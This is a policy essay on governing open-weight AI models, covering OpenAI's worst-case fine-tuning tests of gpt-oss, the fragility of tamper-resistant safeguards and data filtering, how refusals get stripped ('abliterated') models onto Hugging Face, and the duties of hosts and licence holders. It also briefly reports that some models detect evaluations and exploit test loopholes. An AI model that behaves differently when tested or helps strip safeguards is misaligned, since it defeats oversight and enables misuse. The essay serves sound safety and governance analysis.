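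OpenAI's researchers produced one version of gpt-oss that kept its general abilities but almost never refused an unsafe request. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, with a web browser for the biology tasks. They did not test for a third danger in OpenAI's safety policy, AI that improves itself, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from the threshold.

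| Area | Test | Result for the worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of 20% |
| Biology | Unwritten practical knowledge of laboratory work | One point above OpenAI's closed model o3 |
| Biology | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Below the expert baseline, despite extra training on this skill |
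| Biology | Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | Professional-level puzzles | A slight gain, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
| Hacking | Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, the leading open-weight models of the time. The worst-case version was generally more capable in biology than these models, but on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before the extra training.

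According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used the study to assess whether attackers could train the model up to the High threshold, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the worst-case version did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to publish, and that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already obtain.

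The conclusion was reasonable on this evidence, but the biology result left little room for error. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having reached the High threshold in biology, which gpt-oss stayed under. The team also acknowledged that its training data were limited and its tools simple, and that a real attacker might do better with more elaborate software. It did not give the rival open models comparable training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

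A low score is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone attacking a live network would probably set off alarms long before then, but someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can fail hundreds of times unnoticed.

### Stronger models since August 2025

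The hacking result was reassuring mainly because gpt-oss was a poor agent. It misjudged how long commands would take, used its tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches too soon. More training in hacking did little to fix these general weaknesses, but newer models have far fewer of them. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox when Epoch AI tested it, so a developer with a model like that could not repeat OpenAI's argument that even a specially trained version fails at realistic attacks.

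Comparisons with o3 are also out of date. A developer today would have to compare its model with much stronger systems, such as OpenAI's Astra. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High, and that developers should consider a model's total risk as well as the marginal risk it adds.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured how much more dangerous Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models became when someone removed their safeguards. The models had between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, and the increase in danger was greater for larger models. A developer that tests only the published version, which still refuses harmful requests, will therefore tend to underestimate the danger of its largest models the most.

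Some models now behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Concordia AI saw signs that DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's approach probably reduces the problem somewhat, because the extra training rewards a model for showing everything it can do.

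Even without such behaviour, a clean result proves less than it seems to. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate consistent with that result is about:

3 / *n*

After 100 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Testers would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row to lower this limit to one in 10,000. The calculation assumes that later attackers will use the same methods as the testers, which is unlikely over several years.

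David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, made the same point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in testimony that Zhang quotes. He said current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", and he did not expect investment to solve this soon. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. For an open-weight developer, which cannot add safeguards later, an inconclusive test is a strong reason not to publish.

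### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers would not need such accurate forecasts if they could make models that resist dangerous changes. In tamper-resistant training, the developer tries to build in safeguards that take a great deal of further training to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one such method as the first to withstand the attacks its inventors tried, and argued that tamper resistance was a tractable problem.

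Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors often report that their safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers later attacked the same kinds of safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps (small updates to the model's weights). Safeguards that held longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

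A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. Before training some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms from a list. In the strictest version, it discarded any document with at least two matches, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

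The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after the main training could resist, but only about 0.05% of the text originally used to train the filtered models.

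But filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant text in the prompt, a filtered model could still use it to answer questions. A model connected to a search engine might find such a text by itself. An additional safeguard reduced this weakness in unmodified models, but none of the defences they tested withstood their strongest attacks. Filtering is most useful against people who don't know what to look for, and less useful against experts who already have the right papers.

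More recent work has lowered estimates of how much protection filtering provides. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that an attacker with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing time. They also compared protein models with and without viral proteins in their training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. In one test, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the improvement from the smallest model to the largest was only 36% as large for filtered models as for unfiltered ones. On other proteins, the gains were about equal.

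Further training restored the filtered models' lost abilities for about $80 even at the largest size, although the cost rose with model size. The original loss was also uneven, since much of it involved a single family of viruses and abilities related to some other families barely changed. A developer could therefore remove all the data it meant to remove and still leave some dangerous abilities nearly intact.

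In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent durability of the *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear under different test conditions. They argue that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it.

Filtering still has some value despite these results. It makes an unmodified model less helpful to a casual user, and an attacker needs suitable data and some skill to reverse it. But the $100 estimate makes it hard to justify publishing a model that would be unacceptable without the filtering.

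There is also little evidence from models of the size now in dispute. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one of the few cases from a leading developer. The company filtered some hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related data sets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction.

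Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot and Alibaba both removed hacking data from recent models, so the evidence that filtering works is weakest for the danger they chose to address.

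### How common are worst-case tests?

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported testing it before release with deliberately harmful training. They described 16 unsolved technical problems and found no standard procedure for such tests. Researchers do not yet know which modifications a tester can skip, and trying them all would cost too much.

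*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four criteria for proportional evaluation, meaning tests suited to the risks specific to publishing weights. One family met all four, and most met none. Because there is no agreed standard, a company can say it tested a model thoroughly when it tested only the version it published.

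*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's Swiss developers do worst-case testing by making versions of each release candidate with the refusals removed and testing those too. They also give outside evaluators access to these versions, and a single serious and likely risk can block a release. This costs less than OpenAI's testing because it draws out the model's existing knowledge without trying to add to it. But since a public project with far less money than OpenAI can do it, commercial developers have little excuse for not doing at least as much.

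Even a thorough test covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. OpenAI tested for biology and hacking because misuse in those areas could lead to catastrophes. But some of the clearest evidence of misuse concerns image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A test for biological or hacking ability would not have predicted this.

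Developers also find it hard to check whether a forecast was right, because they have no logs from downloaded copies of a model. If the public hears of no attacks involving the model, the test may have been accurate, or attackers may have kept quiet.

### What a developer could truthfully certify

A developer can certify what it did and what it found, but not what other people will later be able to do with the model. The table applies this distinction to some statements that an agreement might require.

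| Statement | Could a developer truthfully make it today? |
|---|---|
| "Our team, with this budget and these tools, could not raise the model above this score." | Yes |
| "On these tests, the model added little to what people could download on this date." | Yes |
| "We removed this material from the training data." | Yes, but the model may still have the ability or regain it |
| "The model's refusals will survive modification." | No |
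| "Nobody will be able to use this model to build a biological weapon." | No |

The first statement is the most useful, but its value depends on how hard the team tried. A company that wants to publish has a reason to make a weak attempt, such as assigning two junior engineers for a week, and report that it failed. An agreement should therefore set a minimum budget and duration, list the dangers to test for, and give an outside team the same access. OpenAI used its best training methods, and its paper describes the attacker it assumed, so readers can judge whether that attacker was strong enough. A signatory should also report how uncertain its estimate is. Tse and colleagues argue that estimates for open weights are more uncertain than those for models behind a controlled API.

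Suppose an agreement sets the limit at a 15% success rate on a dangerous task, and a developer spends $2 million making its model as harmful as possible. If that version succeeds 14% of the time, the developer can truthfully certify that it stayed below the limit. But a better search tool or training method could easily raise the rate to 16% within a year, when the weights would already be public. A sensible agreement would require a test result well below 15%, with a larger margin for abilities that are improving quickly.

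A failed test is much firmer evidence than a passed one. If the developer's own staff can push the model past the limit, so can others with similar resources, and no later discovery will make the model safer. A signatory can therefore keep a promise not to publish any model that its own team, or an agreed outside team, has pushed past the limit. If a model passes and other researchers later get a much higher score from the public weights, the signatories will know they need a harder test for the next model.

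## Can hosts and modifiers take over the duties?

Companies that run an open-weight model for customers can take over most of the duties that the developer loses. They can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and stop offering the model. Sites that distribute weights can refuse or remove a version, but they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Few rules require either group to act, and neither can control copies that people run themselves.

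### From the download page to the application

In July 2024, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, published guidance that divides up this work. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, it covers model providers, adapters (called modifiers here), hosting services and application developers, who can each do different things. The table shows what each can do after the developer has published the weights.

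| Who | Check identity | Monitor use | Remove a version | Report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution site | Can make people apply before they download | Sees downloads only | Can delete the page, but not existing copies | Can pass on complaints about a version |
| Modifier | Can restrict downloads of its own version | Sees nothing unless it also runs the model | Can delete its own upload | Can report dangers it finds while testing |
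| Company that runs the model | Can ask for an account, payment details or proof of identity | Can screen every request | Can stop offering the model | Can report misuse and keep the logs |
| Application maker | Knows its own users | Sees what they type into the application | Can switch to another model | Often hears of harm first |

Suppose a start-up builds a tutoring application on a modified Qwen model that a cloud company runs, and someone uses the application to write malware. The start-up can see the conversation and close the account. The cloud company can check whether its other customers are making similar requests, and Hugging Face can take down the modified version if it is unusually dangerous. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, will learn about the incident only if one of them reports it.

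### Rules and removals at Hugging Face

Huang (2026) writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share models, data and applications. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion, and Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder.

Hugging Face already has a tool for checking identity. Some models on the site are gated, so users must apply to download them, as *When Models Meet Users* (2026) explains. In most cases the uploader chooses whether to gate a model, and a modifier who wants a wide audience has little reason to.

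Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* adds that before uploading content, people must act to reduce the risk that others will use it to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts.

Hugging Face has enforced the ban on hacking models unevenly. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning someone had edited out its refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 without refusals and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. A different group described its version as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware.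 Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one.

The company may distinguish between models that lack refusals and models advertised for attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Security researchers have good reasons to want such a model. But an uploader can get around a rule based on advertising by choosing a more neutral name. GitHub, a site for sharing code, has a better rule for tools that create fake images and other synthetic media, because it also considers how a project is configured, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give users.

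Hugging Face could easily afford to review the models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In July there were more than 6,500 of them, about 0.2% of all models on the site. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 3,250 hours, or roughly two years for one person. Uploaders would soon drop the tags, however, and reviewers would then have to test models to find the ones without refusals.

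Reporting a model is also awkward. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository (the page that holds a model's files) opens a public discussion. This works well for a broken file, but if a model gives usable instructions for an attack, a public report shows readers where to find it. The company also takes reports by email. Transformer asked in 2025 whether Hugging Face also looked for violations itself, but a spokesperson did not answer, according to its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

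### What monitoring could reveal

Hugging Face also lets people use models in a web browser through applications called Spaces. A letter by US Senator Margaret Hassan dated 30 July 2026 (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites a review of nearly 500 Spaces by AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology companies. Only 3% of the Spaces showed signs of checking the model's output, and none checked users' prompts or images.

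AI Forensics also set up Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and recorded what people asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total. Of these, more than 80% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and nearly 7% involved a minor. This is strong evidence that whoever runs a model can detect misuse that its developer would never see.

Hugging Face reportedly says it cannot filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Even if that is true, it could require people who build image-editing Spaces to add a filter before the Space goes public. Hassan asked the company what review it had done before publication and which technical limits prevented filtering.

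### Moving to another site

When one site bans a model, users can move it to another. In 2025, payment companies pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image models, into banning models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, where they remained available.

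China's government has blocked Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, so a ban by Hugging Face alone would have little effect there. Chinese users can download models from ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. The two companies would have to cooperate to remove a dangerous version from both sites, or their governments would have to make them.

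Sites could share digital fingerprints of the files they remove and automatically block exact copies, but small changes to the weights would defeat this matching. Researchers have developed ways to identify which model a modified version came from and to watermark the weights. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that both make anonymous misuse harder.

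### The EU's one-third test for modifiers

Under the EU's AI Act, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only after changing a model significantly, which Tse and colleagues describe as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests treating a modifier as a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

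Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so a third is 1.1 × 10^24. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, a modifier would reach the limit after training on this many tokens:

1.1 × 10^24 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^12

That is five trillion tokens. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they used up to 300 million tokens, roughly 16,000 times fewer. Abliteration takes even less computing power.

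The test is a sensible way to find companies that have in effect built a new model. A firm that trained DeepSeek-V3 on another six trillion tokens of medical text would have to document the result. But someone who removes a model's refusals will almost never count as a provider, even though that change may matter far more to the public.

Regulators could add a second test based on whether the modifier removed safeguards. The Commission would struggle to enforce it because many of the people it covered would be hobbyists with anonymous accounts in other countries. A distribution site could enforce it more easily. The site could require every uploader to name the original model and state whether the new version still refuses harmful requests, then check a sample and delete versions whose uploaders made false statements.

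### Companies that run models for customers

Large cloud companies often pass a model's licence terms on to their customers. Microsoft says that Azure customers accept these terms when they use its serverless option, in which Microsoft manages the hardware. Amazon's Bedrock handles the agreement for each outside developer's model separately, according to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses*. If the model has an MIT License, there are almost no terms to pass on, so any limits on use have to come from the cloud company's own rules.

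Some hosts make money by offering models with fewer limits. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and sells access to the modified model. Even so, a government can deal with such a company more easily than with a downloaded model, because the company has customers, payments and servers.

A developer could write a duty to report misuse into its licence. A host that detected a serious attack would then have to tell the developer, which could use the information to change its next model. DeepSeek uses the MIT License, which contains no such duty, so it depends on other companies that run its models to report misuse voluntarily.

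### GLM-5.3's licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License in June 2026, as SemiAnalysis notes, but wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review if they want to offer the model as a service. Other users can run, fine-tune and commercially use the model without a review, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

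According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence follows the MIT text almost word for word apart from this condition. The condition applies to businesses that let others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. It counts the revenue of the company and its affiliates over any twelve consecutive months. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are well above the limit.

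Reviewing the largest hosts could be useful, because one decision about such a host would affect many customers. But limiting reviews to them exempts the hosts most likely to cause trouble. Microsoft, which already has security staff and account checks, would need a review, while a start-up selling a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would not. In the remarks IT之家 reports, Li does not say who would carry out the review or what would count as passing.

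The clause may also have a commercial purpose, because it makes it harder for the biggest cloud companies to compete with Z.ai's own service, much as Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max does. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has a standard licence and almost five times as many downloads, according to noze, so most people who download a GLM-5.3 model never encounter the condition.

Many other custom terms protect developers' income. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists limits on commercial use and volume, branding requirements, and bans on using a model to improve a competitor's. It also lists restrictions on acceptable use, the terms most relevant to safety.

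### Why permissive licences leave no room for limits

The MIT License grants the right to use, copy, modify and sell the work "without limitation". A developer that releases a model under this licence and lists banned uses on its website therefore contradicts its own licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that the licence will often override the list. They reach a similar conclusion about Apache 2.0, which sets out all its conditions for redistribution and does not require users to accept anything.

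A separate policy also has a weak legal basis. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless the user had notice of them. Copyright may not cover model weights either, since it requires a human author. If it doesn't, a licence based on copyright might give the developer little to enforce.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but far fewer had a policy on acceptable use:

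| Document | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-related fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out of the count because the models' cards and licences did not mention it. They found no link between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its card covered safety. A card that warns that a model can produce harmful content, but doesn't say how the model was tested, gives a host little help in choosing filters.

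### How use restrictions fade

Even when a developer restricts use, modifiers often fail to repeat the restriction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face, using data from October 2025, and identified about a million links between original and derived models. They then took 1,916 originals with ethical restrictions, such as bans on surveillance or malware, and traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification.

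The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, the share remaining after *n* steps is:

0.5^(*n* / 1.31)

After three steps, about a fifth of the models would still show a restriction. Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could find enough public evidence to judge which terms applied. After one step, an outsider could do so for 38% of models. The share rose above half at some later steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh, a point they call the "governance horizon".

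The researchers compared these results with PyPI, a site that distributes Python software. Licences there became less restrictive over the first two steps and then changed little. Software packages include a machine-readable list of the packages they depend on. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities automatically, but its maker has to copy the restrictions by hand.

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found the same pattern. Of the parent models used for fine-tuning, 10.22% lacked a licence, compared with 25.92% of their fine-tuned versions. In 8.05% of cases, the modifier replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. The paper's possible explanation is that people who have spent money on fine-tuning wrongly believe the result is entirely theirs. Google's terms for its Gemma models explicitly require anyone who passes on a modified version to include the original agreement,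 as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes, but a modifier can ignore that requirement too.

Application makers preserve even fewer restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI, which often ban certain uses, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. An honest company that builds on such an application may not know that the model's original developer banned what the company is doing.

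These findings concern whether people can see a restriction, which may still be legally binding after it disappears from view. Xu and colleagues also left out repositories with restricted access, whose owners may take more care over terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps from an original. But much of the loss of restrictions happens at the first step, so shorter chains of modification do not solve the problem.

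Hugging Face could slow the fading of licence terms. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that copies a parent's terms to any version without a licence. When the site applied the rule to fewer than half of those versions, the horizon stayed at seven steps, partly because many models have no ancestor with clear terms to copy. A second simulated rule required a licence for every version and assumed a restrictive one when the original terms were unknown. Under that rule, the horizon rose to about 8.5 steps on average at 50% enforcement and to 19.8 at 75%.

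A required declaration would help companies that want to follow the rules, but it would not stop a criminal. Removing dangerous versions and monitoring hosted services are more useful against misuse than better licences.

### Keeping models out of government work

Governments can also influence which models their suppliers use. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported. A contractor that wanted to keep its government business would have a strong reason to comply with such a ban.

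Such a rule would select models by country, which is a poor guide to how easily criminals can misuse them. It would not cover American models such as Ergo and Muse Spark Open, and anyone outside government work could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could protect agencies from hidden flaws in a foreign model or from dependence on a foreign supplier, but those problems are different from misuse by the public.

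Contractors might also struggle to tell which models the rule covered. Some modifiers do not say which model they started from, so a contractor could buy an American company's product without knowing that it was a fine-tuned Chinese model. The government would need suppliers to disclose which models their products are built on, and could check these disclosures with the tracing methods that Tse and colleagues describe.

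### Private copies, foreign hosts and hardware

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban on dangerous models could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. The usual objection to controls on hosts is that criminals will download the weights and run them privately. MacCarthy replies that most people would find the underground alternatives unattractive. He compares the ban to those on guns and pirated films, which governments enforce even though some people evade them.

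This reply is convincing for casual misuse but weaker for hacking, because a small criminal group can use one copy of a model to attack thousands of victims. MacCarthy accepts that hosts outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty and wants the US to cooperate with China to control dangerous models. The two governments would first have to agree on which models are dangerous.

Duties on hosts also cost money. A large cloud company can add identity checks and filters to its existing systems, but a university that runs a model for its students may have to build them from scratch. Exempting small hosts, as GLM-5.3's licence does, would save them this expense, but criminals would then know which hosts to use. A better rule might base exemptions on what a host's models can do, so that a small company would have new duties if it offered a strong hacking model but not if it offered only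 a weak translation model.

Monitoring also takes away some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive. A law firm may refuse to let a host's staff read its questions, even if it is doing nothing wrong. Hosts can have software scan requests and show staff only the suspicious ones, but some customers will still prefer to run their own copy, so strict monitoring could drive away honest customers as well as criminals.

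Running a private copy of one of the strongest models still requires data-centre hardware, which most people would have to rent. Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it would need eleven Nvidia H100s, which are common data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company that rents out processors does not normally see which model a customer is running, but it could, without reading any prompts, check the identity of anyone who rents a dozen or more.

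Many ordinary start-ups rent that much hardware, so the check would produce a long list of customers and few obvious suspects. It would be most useful after an attack, when investigators knew the rough date and could look up who was renting then. If models for home computers keep catching up as quickly as Epoch AI found, people could run a model with the same ability at home after about a year, and the check would miss them.
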